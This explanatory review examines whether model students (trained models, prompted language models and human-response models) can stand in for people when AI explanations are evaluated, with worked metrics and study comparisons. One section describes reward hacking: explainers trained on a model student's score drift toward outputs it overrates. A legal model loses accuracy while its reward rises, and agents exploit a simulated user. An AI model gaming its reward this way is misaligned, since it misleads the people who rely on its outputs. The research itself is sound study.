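# Can model students stand in for people when explanations are tested?

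## What is a model student, and why use one instead of a person?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. An explanation can be a few highlighted words, a list of the features that weighed most in a decision, a similar past case, or a paragraph that a language model writes about its own answer. The many methods for producing explanations often disagree. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) compared seven ways of picking out the words behind a verdict on a film review. All but one pair of methods shared less than a third of their chosen words.

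Researchers therefore need a way to tell good explanations from poor ones. Some measure only properties of the explanation itself, such as its length or how closely it matches the system's internal computation. Others collect people's opinions of it. In an outcome-based test, researchers give the explanation to a recipient who has a task to do and measure whether the recipient does the task better. The obvious recipient is a person, but researchers increasingly use a machine-learning system instead, called a *model student*.

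### Measuring the gain

The test yields one number, the accuracy gain:

$$\text{accuracy gain} = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

Take an AI system that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and a newcomer who has to guess its verdict on 100 reviews. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The newcomer gets 62 right unaided and 71 right with the system's key words highlighted, a gain of 9 points. An old hand who knows the system well goes from 90 to 93, a gain of only 3. But the old hand had just 10 points left to win, and the newcomer had 38. This remaining room is the headroom, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide by it:

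$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

The newcomer now scores 9/38, or 24%, and the old hand 3/10, or 30%, so their order reverses. A normalised gain of 1 means that the explanation removed every error, and a negative value means that it misled the student. The correction makes scores noisier when a student has little room to improve. One more lucky guess would raise the old hand's score by 10 percentage points, but the newcomer's by less than 3.

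Accuracy without the explanation is easy to measure incorrectly. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had human participants study 16 examples with the system's outputs, predict its outputs on new cases, study the same 16 examples again with explanations added, and then predict the new cases a second time. They chose the cases so that the system was wrong on half of them, which kept participants from scoring well just by judging the reviews correctly. However, studying the same material twice may help a little even without explanations. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning each participant to a single condition, including one with no explanations.

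### Three tasks for the recipient

The right answer depends on the task. Suppose a reviewer who liked a film writes, "The plot drags, but the last half hour is a delight." The classifier labels the review negative, and the explanation highlights "drags".

If the task is to predict the AI system's output, the right answer is "negative", because that is what the system outputs, even if it is mistaken. Researchers call a system simulatable when people can make such predictions. In forward simulation, the recipient predicts the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the recipient sees the input, output and explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input, such as one where "wanders" replaces "drags". *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses only counterfactual simulation, as do Mayne and colleagues, who illustrate it with two patients differing only in age.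 If a model diagnoses heart disease in one but not the other, a good explanation of that diagnosis should mention age.

If the task is to judge what is true, the right answer is "positive". Shu and colleagues set a task of this kind, in which people read a short social-media post and decide whether a person or an AI system wrote it. The explanations are hints that begin "Look for" and point to features of the text without giving a verdict. In other studies, the recipient also sees the system's own answer and has to decide when to follow it. This introduces reliance, which is how often a person acts on the system's answer instead of their own judgement or a check. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) score such cases by how well the person and the system perform together.

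The recipient may also have to learn a skill from the explanations and later use it alone. Kenny and colleagues give the example of a medical student who learns diagnostic rules from an AI system and then diagnoses without it. A similar example for film reviews would be a trainee who has to sort next week's batch by hand.

The same explanation can have very different effects on the three tasks. For example, "The system's verdict is negative" reveals the answer in forward simulation. For judging what is true, it is only as reliable as the classifier, which is wrong about this review, so the explanation misleads. It also teaches no skill. Because an explanation can reveal the system's answer, Hase and Bansal's forward test never attached one to a case that participants had to predict.

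### Four kinds of model student

A *trained student* gets explanations only while it is learning. Pruthi and colleagues train two copies of a model to imitate the review classifier. Both copies learn from the same reviews, labelled with the classifier's verdicts, and one of them also receives the highlighted words. Then both label new reviews with no highlights to go on. If $f_T$ is the classifier (the teacher) and $f_S$ the student, the student's simulation accuracy is the share of new reviews $x$ on which the two agree:

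$$A(f_S, f_T) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}\{f_S(x) = f_T(x)\}\big]$$

The accuracy gain is this figure for the copy that had highlights minus the figure for the copy that had none. The highlights can be used in training in two ways. One is to add a penalty that pushes the student's attention, the weight it places on each word, towards the highlighted words. The other is to add an exercise in which the student predicts which words are highlighted.

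Withholding explanations at test time prevents them from revealing the answers. Otherwise, a worthless method could highlight the first word of every positive review and the second word of every negative one, and a student that saw those highlights would score perfectly. In principle, an "explanation" could still consist of all the classifier's internal parameters, which the student could copy. Pruthi and colleagues address this by allowing only formats that people can read and by using students built differently from the teacher.

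A *trained reader* still has the explanation at test time. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) encode the review and its highlights together as numbers, train a model to predict the classifier's verdict from the pair, and test it on new pairs. The model receives what a participant in the matching human study would see on screen and has to give the answer the participant would be asked for. The question need not be about a single review. In one of their tasks, the model has to detect whether a system's training data contained a systematic error. The reader's accuracy indicates how much information about the answer the explanation carries, not how much of it a person would extract. Chen and colleagues deliberately leave human biases out of the simulation. They advise against treating its accuracy as a forecast of human accuracy,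 and recommend considering only statistically significant differences between explanation methods.

A *simulated user* is a language model that the researcher prompts without training it. The prompt contains roughly what a participant would have read: the instructions, some reviews with the classifier's verdicts, the explanations, and a new review. The model replies with a verdict. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "automated simulatability" when the language model has to predict another system's outputs, and its test data include film reviews. Kenny and colleagues also prompt models that accept images as well as text, so the prompt can include a picture of the data that participants saw. They collect answers other than verdicts too, such as how willing the "participant" would be to act on a piece of advice. Some prompts ask the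 model to play a person, and others just give it the task. In both cases the model can use what it learned in its original training, including roughly what a negative review looks like.

A *human-response model* predicts the answers people will give, including their mistakes, while the other three attempt the task themselves. Shu and colleagues recorded 21,263 decisions by people who had each read a text and a hint. They passed every text and hint through a language model, took the 5,120 numbers that represent them inside the model, and trained five small neural networks to turn those numbers into the probability that a person chooses each answer. The prediction is the average of the five networks' outputs. A version for film reviews would take in the review and the highlights, and might predict a 0.7 probability that a reader answers "negative". If the true answer is "positive", the predicted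 human accuracy for that explanation is 0.3.

### The cost of asking people

Few researchers test explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of research papers and found 18,254 on explainable AI, of which 128 (0.7%) reported a study with human participants. They searched titles and abstracts for particular phrases, so they will have missed some, but they calculate that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%.

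Studies with people yield little data for the effort. Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates in person, at 15 dollars an hour, and collected 2,166 answers. These were split across five explanation methods and two kinds of data, so each method had only 181 to 320 answers on film reviews, with 95% confidence intervals that reached 9 to 13 points either side of the estimate. A true five-point gain in accuracy would have been hard to distinguish from no gain. Because such intervals shrink with the square root of the sample size, narrowing them to three points would take roughly ten times as many answers or more. The participants also had only 16 examples to learn from before predicting 16 or 32 new cases, while a model can train on thousands, as Pruthi and colleagues point out.

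Studies can be much larger when models both give the explanations and make the predictions. Mayne and colleagues tested the explanations of 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of questions. Five other models made each prediction with and without the explanation, for a total of about 1.26 million predictions. At this scale, a researcher can try dozens of explanation methods and settings, while a human study has room for only a handful. Chen and colleagues recommend using model students as a cheap way to choose which candidates are worth testing in a human study.

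A newer reason is that researchers now train models to explain, and training needs far more judgements than evaluation does. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts, a reward function scores each one, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, applied it to a language model that receives a problem and its solution and writes an explanation connecting them. A student model then reads the explanation, and the reward rises with the probability the student gives to the correct solution. A second term lowers the reward when the explanation takes steps to which the student would assign low probability given only the problem, because otherwise the explainer could score well by repeating the solution.

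The main training run by Cetin and colleagues had 125 steps of 1,024 explanations each, so it needed 128,000 scores. Shu and colleagues spent four months collecting 21,263 human decisions from 2,452 volunteers. At that pace, collecting one human judgement of each explanation in the training run would take about two years, and each step would have to wait for the scores from the step before. Shu and colleagues avoided this delay by collecting human decisions once and then using the human-response model to score about 27,000 explanations, based on their set-up.

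Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use the accuracy gain in training. They want the reasoning a model writes before answering to reveal what influenced the answer, such as a remark in the question that a Stanford professor favours option B. A second model predicts the first model's answer to the same question with the remark removed, once after seeing the reasoning and once without seeing it. The reasoning scores +1 if it turns a wrong prediction into a right one and −1 if it does the reverse. No person could supply that comparison for every sample, not least because someone who has read the reasoning cannot then predict as if they had not.

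### When the gain is meant for people

Sometimes the explanations are meant for the model student itself. Cetin and colleagues wanted explanations for distillation, which means training one model on text that another model has produced. For that purpose, the explanations succeed if the student models learn more from them, whether or not a person would benefit too.

Most explanations, however, are meant for people, such as a doctor, a moderator, or an engineer checking a system before release. For these uses, a model student's gain is useful only so far as it predicts the human gain, which it can do in a stronger or a weaker sense. Suppose that explanations A, B and C raise a model student's accuracy by 12, 8 and 3 points. If they raise people's accuracy by 4, 2 and 1 points, the results show *transfer*, because each explanation also helps people, and *rank agreement*, because the order is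 the same. But the model student's gains are three to four times as large as the human gains. If the human gains are instead 1, 5 and 2, all three gains transfer, but a researcher who used the model student to choose an explanation would pick A, which helps people least. And if A doesn't help people at all, a developer who trained an explainer to raise the model student's score could end up with one that produces more explanations like A.

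## What would make a model student a valid stand-in?

A researcher who calls a model student "valid" could mean several things: that it is right as often as people are, that it gains as much from an explanation, that it gains when they gain, that it puts explanations in the same order, or that training an explainer to raise its score will also help people. One piece of notation covers them all. Let $\mu_H(e)$ be people's average accuracy with explanation $e$, and $\mu_M(e)$ the model student's. Kenny and colleagues write the model's average as the human average plus an error that depends on the explanation:

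$$\mu_M(e) = \mu_H(e) + \varepsilon(e)$$

With 0 standing for "no explanation", the model student's gain is the human gain plus a difference between two errors:

$$\mu_M(e) - \mu_M(0) = \big[\mu_H(e) - \mu_H(0)\big] + \big[\varepsilon(e) - \varepsilon(0)\big]$$

| Claim | What has to hold | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Same accuracy level | $\varepsilon(e)$ is close to zero for every explanation and for none | Forecasting how often people will be right |
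| Same size of gain | $\varepsilon(e)$ is close to $\varepsilon(0)$ | Reporting how much an explanation helps |
| Same direction of gain | The model's gain and the human gain have the same sign | Saying whether an explanation helps or harms |
| Same ranking | Both averages put the explanations in the same order | Screening: choosing which explanations to test on people |
| Safe training reward | Explanations that score higher in training also help people more | Training an explainer |

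Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, set a lower standard for using model students to screen conditions than for using them to measure effects. Screening only requires ranking the conditions correctly, while measurement also requires reproducing the baseline level and the sizes of the differences between conditions. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, note that agreement with human results in past studies cannot guarantee agreement in a new one. They accept unadjusted simulations for exploratory work, such as choosing which designs to try, but call for a human sample and a statistical correction to confirm any claim about people.

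### Which claims imply which

If a model student matched people's accuracy exactly, both without an explanation and with each one tested, it would also show the correct gain or loss from each explanation and rank the explanations correctly. A close match can still get the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy from 60% to 64% but lowers a model student's from 65% to 59%. The model student's accuracy is within five points of people's in both conditions, but it falls by 6 points where theirs rises by 4.

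*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) found this problem on a large scale. Three language models simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 climate-related interventions. On a 100-point scale, the models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, about as much as those of two simple regression models (23 to 24 points). But their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions'. Li and Ji then chose the prompt whose simulated answers best fitted people who had received no intervention, as a researcher without experimental results would. That prompt made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome, while a prompt that this test did not consistently favour made them more accurate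 in eight of nine.

Errors too small to notice in single answers can do the same damage if they vary with the condition. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but the effect calculated from its labels was off by roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 40% of the time.

Conversely, a model student can match people's gain without matching their scores. If people go from 60% to 64% and the model student goes from 80% to 84%, the gain is the same. But the model student must start low enough to have room for that gain. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) simulated a group discussion in which a facilitator had helped people bring out 2.9 more of 30 facts. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 playing every member, the groups brought out 27.24 facts without a facilitator,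 so a facilitator could have added at most 2.76.

Rank agreement does not imply that the direction of the effects is right. If three explanations change people's accuracy by −6, −3 and −1 points and a model student's by +2, +5 and +9, the order is the same but every sign is wrong. Including the no-explanation condition in the ranking, as Kenny and colleagues recommend, would reveal the error, because that condition would rank first for people and last for the model student. The order can also be wrong when the direction is right, as in the earlier example where the explanation that helped the model student most helped people least.

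Agreement on the direction of an effect is also easy to overrate. Hullman and colleagues describe a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human result was not significant. A model student that gains from nearly every explanation won't help identify the ones that fail with people, even though it will agree with people about those that work.

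### When wrong scores give the right order

Screening can tolerate large errors. Suppose that people do better with explanation $a$ than with explanation $b$. The model student's gap between them is

$$\mu_M(a) - \mu_M(b) = \big[\mu_H(a) - \mu_H(b)\big] + \big[\varepsilon(a) - \varepsilon(b)\big]$$

Any error that the two explanations share cancels out. What remains can pull against the human gap, but cannot overturn it if it is smaller. So the order is safe when

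$$|\varepsilon(a) - \varepsilon(b)| < |\mu_H(a) - \mu_H(b)|$$

Kenny and colleagues compare this to two miscalibrated thermometers, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer if their errors differ by less than the rooms' temperatures do.

Take three explanations with these invented results:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 60 | 62 | 65 |
| Model's error | +20 | +21 | +15 |
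| Model's accuracy | 80 | 83 | 80 |

A and B keep their order because their errors differ by one point and the human gap is two. The errors for B and C differ by six points, but the human gap is only three, so their order reverses. C, which helps people most, ties with A, which helps them least. These distortions arise because the errors are unequal, not because they are large. If all three errors had been +20, the model would have scored 80, 82 and 85, which overstates every human score but preserves the gaps between them.

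The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because unequal errors can also widen the better explanation's lead. If C's error were +30, it would differ from B's by nine points, three times the human gap. The condition would fail, but the model would score 95 with C and correctly rank it first. The order reverses only when the difference in errors is in the opposite direction to the human gap and larger than it.

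A researcher cannot check the condition before a human study, because both sides of it contain human averages. But past comparisons with people may indicate how much the errors vary. If no two errors differ by more than six points, any model gap above six points must have the same sign as the human gap. By this rule, B's three-point lead over C would be too small to establish the sign of the human gap. Statistical significance, the filter Chen and colleagues recommend, is not enough, because a model gap of half a point becomes significant with enough test cases.

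Kenny and colleagues expect rankings to carry over to people best when the explanations differ in kind, because people's results then tend to lie further apart. Their experiments compare the rankings from 14 models with those from five human studies. However, when explanations differ in kind, the model's errors are also more likely to differ. Two versions of one highlighting method probably share most of their error, but they hardly differ in usefulness.

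A single figure for rank agreement can hide this. Wang and Hu used a study in which 50 people read the opening of an AI system's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The 15 conditions combined five subject areas with three degrees of confidence in the wording. Qwen 72B, an open language model, ordered the conditions much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 means an identical order), although its reliance rates were off by 31 percentage points on average. Much of that agreement came from the wording. People relied on confident openings 83% to 90% of the time and on doubtful ones 6% to 15%, so the model could rank confident openings above doubtful ones even if its errors were large and uneven. With the wording held constant, no two subjects differed by much more than ten points. The human data were clear enough to determine the order in eight of those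 comparisons between subjects, and the model got five right.

### Why a good ranking does not make a good reward

Screening compares existing explanations, whereas a training reward has to score explanations that nobody has written yet. If people and a model student rank 30 explanations in the same order, the researcher learns something about the model student's errors on those 30 but nothing about its errors on others. During training, the explainer starts to produce new kinds of explanation, and the reward reinforces whichever score highest. An explanation can score high because it helps people a lot or because the model student greatly overrates it, and the reward does not distinguish the two cases. Among explanations that help people equally, training favours the ones that the model student overrates most.

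*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small invented example that carries over if its "acceptability" stands for usefulness to people:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs before training | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| True value | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Reward | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

The reward ranks the two common outputs correctly. A validation study of 30 randomly drawn outputs would probably look reassuring, since it has a 55% chance ($0.98^{30}$) of missing output 3. But a training step with 1,024 samples, as in Cetin and colleagues' main run, would contain about 20 copies of output 3. Training that fully maximizes the reward produces only output 3, and the average true value falls from 0.74 to 0.4.

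An error that is the same for every explanation does not do this harm, because a reward that differs from the true one by a constant still ranks every output correctly (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026). Errors are dangerous when they grow with something an explainer can easily supply. The same paper cites a case in which a changed prompt raised a "rationale alignment" score from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking wording, without making the system more precise at identifying defects. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model lost 43 percentage points of accuracy during training while its reward rose. Its answers became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

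Harm may also appear only late in training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which a fixed model replaced human judges so researchers could track the "true" reward throughout training. This reward rose at first, then fell as the trained model moved further from its starting point. Other rewards may bring steady improvement or immediate decline, so a good result early in training is weak evidence of how a longer run will go. Retraining the reward on fresh human feedback slows the decline, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), but each round helps less than the last.

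Another mismatch is that a study of explanation methods averages over many cases, while a training reward scores one explanation of one case. A model student could rank the methods correctly on average and still be poor at telling a good explanation of a particular film review from a bad one. Similarly, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* that simulations which predicted individuals better did not reliably predict the population better.

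The direct test of a model student is to train an explainer with it and then try that explainer on people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, did this for conversational assistants rather than explainers. They trained one assistant with a language model prompted to play the user, and another with a copy of that model fine-tuned on real users' messages. The first assistant's reward rose in training, but the 283 participants in a later study preferred it to the untrained version only 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the second assistant to the untrained version 58% of the time.

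An easier test is to swap in a different model student after training. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained agents with a simulated user that gave almost the same replies every time. The training reward stayed high while performance with another model in the user's role rose and then fell, which the paper calls "user-simulator hacking". More varied replies prevented the fall. *MIMESIS* (2026) proposes judging simulated users both by their fidelity to people and by how well agents trained with them perform elsewhere, though it tested the agents with nine other simulated users and no people. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), when the best model missed a survey result by more than five percentage points, the second-best model erred in the same direction 93% of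 the time.

### Repeated samples are not a population

A researcher can ask a model student the same question thousands of times, but this removes only the random part of its error. If single answers have variance $\sigma_M^2$, the average of $n$ independent answers has an expected squared error of

$$\varepsilon(e)^2 + \frac{\sigma_M^2}{n}$$

and only the last term shrinks. In the example with explanations A, B and C, 10,000 answers would put the model's accuracy with C at 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 79.2% to 80.8%. People's accuracy is 65%.

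Bang and colleagues express this fixed error as a number of people. A model is "worth" $r$ respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of $r$ people. On 961 questions from older surveys, 16 language models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents each, and on 250 recent poll questions between 7 and 49. All 16 combined were worth only 25 on the older questions. These figures concern levels of opinion, so they don't show how well a model would reproduce a gain, but they do show that a large simulated sample may contain little information. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) accordingly limits how many simulated answers a researcher should count, depending on how far the model's answers differ from people's.

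The spread of answers also means something different for models than for people. Human answers vary partly because one person may answer differently on another day, and partly because people differ in expertise, attention and other ways. Repeated samples from one model also vary, but Kenny and colleagues note that this does not show that they reproduce the differences between people. Those differences can determine whether an explanation helps a group overall. If an explanation raises novices' accuracy by 10 points and lowers experts' by 4, average accuracy rises by 3 points in a group with equal numbers of each but falls by 1.2 points in a group with 20% novices. A model can be asked to play different characters, but in Bang and colleagues' tests a panel of 16 personas did not consistently beat a direct request for the percentages.

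### How well would a second human study agree?

Perfect agreement with one human study is the wrong standard for a model student, because the human result is also an estimate. Suppose one explanation truly beats another by three points, and a study measures this gap with a standard error of three points, which takes about 520 independent answers per explanation at accuracies near 62%. The study will find the right order 84% of the time, so two such studies will agree on the order only 73% of the time ($0.84^2 + 0.16^2$). A model student that matched the original study 73% of the time would be doing as well as a repeat of the study with new people. Even a model student that always had the true order would match the original study only 84% of the time.

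Wang and Hu apply this benchmark to the study of 50 people. They estimate that two human studies of that size would differ by 3.5 points on average in their comparisons between subjects. The best model in their main test differed from the human results by 8.3 points, while assuming no difference between subjects would have given an error of 4.6 points. The benchmark is approximate because the original study did not publish individual answers and the calculation treats every choice as independent. Wang and Hu also tested only open models, with up to 72 billion parameters.

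Noise in the human data can make agreement look better than it is as well. Suppose that a researcher declares a match when the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two gains lies within a margin of $\pm\delta$. Shao and colleagues consider a stand-in that ignores the intervention and always shows an effect of exactly zero. If people gained $b$ points with a standard error of $s$, this stand-in passes whenever

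$$|b| + 1.645\,s < \delta$$

A separately simulated model student can pass only if the margin $\delta$ is larger than $1.645\,s$, where $s$ is the standard error of the human gain. Collecting more answers from the model student doesn't change this, because it doesn't reduce the error in the human study. For example, if the human gain is 4 points with a standard error of 2, every such model student fails at margins below 3.3 points. At margins above 7.3 points, even one that never reads the explanation passes.

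Shao and colleagues applied the check to GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from survey experiments. GPT-4 came within a fifth of a standard deviation of the human effect in 58 of them, but a constant prediction of zero would have done the same in 42 of those 58. The other 16 are evidence that GPT-4's predictions responded to the interventions, because a model that didn't respond to them would have produced fewer than two such matches.

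They also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 play respondents who read that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. The message barely changed either people's or the model's intentions to speak out on the subject, which counted as a match. But it shifted people's beliefs about what other Americans think by 0.35 standard deviations, and the model's by 0.07.

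## Do student models trained on explanations rank them as people do?

The first studies to give the same kinds of explanation to model students and to people appeared between 2020 and 2022. The researchers trained a small model for each task, and most of the explanations were highlighted words or numerical scores. The results are fair evidence that such a model can distinguish explanations that make the answer much easier to find from those that do not. There is very little evidence that it ranks explanations of similar quality as people would.

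### Guessing from the highlighted words alone

In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) gave a model and people the same words to read. A classifier labels a film review, an explanation method picks out a few words, and the recipient, either the model or a person, has to guess the label from those words alone, without knowing their original order. The model is very simple. It learns a weight for each word and adds the weights up. In a second task, the classifier judges how two sentences are related, for example whether the first contradicts the second. The recipient sees the whole second sentence but only a few words of the first.

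Two people per task judged 200 cases for each method. Four of the methods explain the same classifier, so their scores are comparable. The gradient method picks the words for which a small change would move the classifier's output most. The attention method picks the words to which the classifier gives most weight, and erasure does the same but deletes each word before looking for the next. The fourth method is an explainer that Treviso and Martins trained jointly with the reader, so that the reader would guess correctly. The figures are the percentages of guesses that matched the classifier:

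| Method | Film reviews, reader | Film reviews, people | Sentence pairs, reader | Sentence pairs, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 84.5 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 65.8 |
| Erasure | 94.0 | 89.3 | 73.5 | 72.5 |
| Attention | 93.0 | 89.3 | 76.5 | 72.0 |
| Jointly trained | 98.5 | 96.8 | 93.5 | 58.0 |

On film reviews, the student model and people ranked the explanation methods in the same order, except that people did equally well with erasure and attention. On sentence pairs, the student model did best with the jointly trained explainer, by 17 points, but people did worst with it, by almost 8. People said they were unsure on 65% of its cases, compared with 25% for attention. In film reviews, the explainer could choose words such as "great" and "excellent", which suggest the same label to anyone. In sentence pairs, few individual words show how the two sentences are related, so the student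 model probably learned associations between words and labels that meant nothing to people. When the explanations were words that people had picked to justify the correct answer, the student model and the human participants both scored about 83%.

The model reader's lead over people also tended to be larger when more words were highlighted. Four other methods had no preset number of words to highlight in a film review. The lead was 5 points with the method that averaged 13 words, 6 to 10 points with two that averaged 24 and 27, and 14.5 points with one that averaged 39. A person has to make sense of the shuffled words, which gets harder as their number grows, while a model can add up 39 weights as easily as five.

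### Learning with highlights and working without them

Pruthi and colleagues used trained student models to compare seven highlighting methods. The students never see highlights at test time. The teacher was a film-review classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018, and it classified 93.5% of reviews correctly. Each method highlighted 10% of the words.

The penalty that draws the student's attention towards the highlighted words, known as attention regularisation, is

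$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\alpha_{\text{expl}}\,\|\,\alpha_{\text{student}}\big)$$

where $\alpha_{\text{expl}}$ spreads its weight evenly over the highlighted words, $\alpha_{\text{student}}$ is the student's own attention, KL measures how far apart the two distributions are, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Pruthi and colleagues call the alternative, an extra exercise in predicting the highlighted words, multitask learning.

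Pruthi and colleagues first checked that students could benefit from good highlights. With 600 reviews that human experts had labelled and highlighted, attention regularisation raised accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. Multitask learning did not help until there were 900 reviews. Accuracy fell as the researchers randomly deleted more highlights (a correlation of −0.72).

The differences between machine-made highlights were smaller. A BERT student with 2,000 training reviews and attention regularisation agreed with the teacher on the following shares of new reviews:

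| Highlights in training | Agreement with the teacher |
|---|---|
| None | 92.6% |
| Random words | 92.4% |
| LIME | 92.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 93.6% |
| Attention | 95.2% |

LIME repeatedly removes words from the review, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's changing outputs, and highlights the words with the largest weights. Integrated gradients adds up a word's influence on the output along a path from a blank input to the real one. Attention ranked first for both BERT students under both ways of learning, and first or nearly first for two students of an older design.

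The students' rankings only partly agreed, so people's rankings could not have matched all of them. Across all pairings of student and learning method, the average Kendall rank correlation was 0.52, which means that two rankings put about 76% of pairs of explanation methods in the same order. The lowest correlation was 0.28, or 64% of pairs. Changing the size and training settings of one kind of student barely changed its rankings (the correlation was 0.95), so the disagreement came mainly from the type of student and the way it learned.

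In the human study, 30 crowdworkers in three groups each saw 60 reviews. They studied 40 with the classifier's verdicts and highlights, then predicted its verdicts on the other 20 without highlights. Their average accuracy was 68% after LIME highlights, 69% after attention highlights and 75% after random ones. None of the differences was statistically significant (p = 0.35 for random against LIME, 0.14 for random against attention, and 0.87 for LIME against attention).

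This result is weak evidence against the students' ranking. If the p-value of 0.14 comes from an ordinary two-sided t-test with ten workers per group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of replacing random highlights with attention highlights runs from about −14 to +2 points. The BERT student gained about 3 points from the same change, just outside that interval. To detect a 3-point gain reliably, the study would have needed well over a hundred workers per group.

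But the two tests also measured different things. Like Hase and Bansal, Pruthi and colleagues chose the reviews for the human test so that the classifier was wrong about half of them. Someone who judged every review correctly would score 50% on that test but 93.5% on the students' test, which kept the natural mix of right and wrong predictions. A student can therefore do well mostly by learning to judge reviews, while people needed to recognize the classifier's mistakes to do well on their test. Nobody knows how much the trained students would have gained on the human test.

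### Does resemblance to human reasons count?

*Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) trains an explainer to make the student more accurate. The explainer highlights words by combining the classifier's 48 attention heads, which each weigh the words differently, and it learns how much each head should count. At every step, the student learns to imitate the classifier and its highlights. The explainer then shifts its weights in the direction that would make the updated student more accurate without highlights. With 500 film reviews, the student agreed with the classifier 91.5% of the time, compared with 81.7% without explanations and 84.8% with the best of five fixed explanation methods.

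Fernandes and colleagues measured how closely the highlights matched words that people had marked as reasons for a verdict. This measure ranked the six methods in almost the same order as the accuracy of students trained on 1,000 reviews did, with only third and fourth place swapped. For image classification, three volunteers ranked four explanations by how well each matched the way they would explain a similar decision. Their ranking matched the students', with the trained explainer first. Neither comparison tested whether people became more accurate.

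These checks show that highlights which help a student tend to resemble human reasons, but not that the highlights help people predict the classifier's output. Pruthi and colleagues decided against asking people for their preferences because a person can tell whether the highlighted words are sensible reasons for an output, but not whether those words caused it.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, measured opinions and accuracy separately, and the two did not go together. They studied explanations written in ordinary sentences, for common-sense questions and for pairs of sentences. The trained reader was T5, a language model that they trained to predict another model's answer from the question, the explanation or both. For each case, let $d$ be +1 if adding the explanation to the question turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse,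 and 0 otherwise. Because an explanation may simply state the answer, they split the cases by whether T5 could get the answer from the explanation alone, and gave both groups equal weight:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar d_{\text{answer given away}} + \bar d_{\text{answer not given away}}\big)$$

Crowdworkers also rated explanations on a five-point scale, and 902 ratings passed a quality filter. The ratings did not rise with $d$, but they were higher when the explanation gave the answer away.

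For the accuracy comparison, three of the researchers took T5's place on 600 cases, which required 1,800 answers. Each of them saw only the question, only the explanation, or both, and never saw the same case twice. They had no training period. Their results compare with T5's as follows:

| Effect of the explanation on T5 | People harmed | No change for people | People helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed (85 cases) | 23 | 56 | 6 |
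| No change (356 cases) | 29 | 278 | 49 |
| Helped (159 cases) | 5 | 104 | 50 |

When an explanation corrected T5, it also corrected the people less than a third of the time. The rank correlation between the explanations' effects on T5 and on the people was 0.29. The average effects were closer, because errors on single cases partly cancel. Explanations raised T5's accuracy by 12 points and the people's by 8 in this sample. The check covered explanations from only human writers and one model, so it could not test whether T5 ranked explanation-writing models as people would.

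### SimEvals and people on three tasks

Chen and colleagues call their simulations SimEvals. They train a separate student model for each explanation method, give it the information a participant would see, and compare the models' test scores.

The three tasks, with their human counterparts, were:

- **Predicting an output.** The recipient predicts whether a system will classify someone in a census dataset as a high earner. The human results come from Hase and Bansal.
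- **Predicting the effect of a change.** The recipient sees an item of furniture's height, length and price, with an importance score for each measurement, and decides whether a longer item would cost more. The data are artificial.
- **Finding a data error.** The recipient decides whether a system learned from faulty data, in which the average age replaced the true age of some high earners. People saw plots of the importance scores for 1,000 individuals.

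For the second and third tasks, Chen and colleagues recruited 20 crowdworkers per condition. Each worker answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions.

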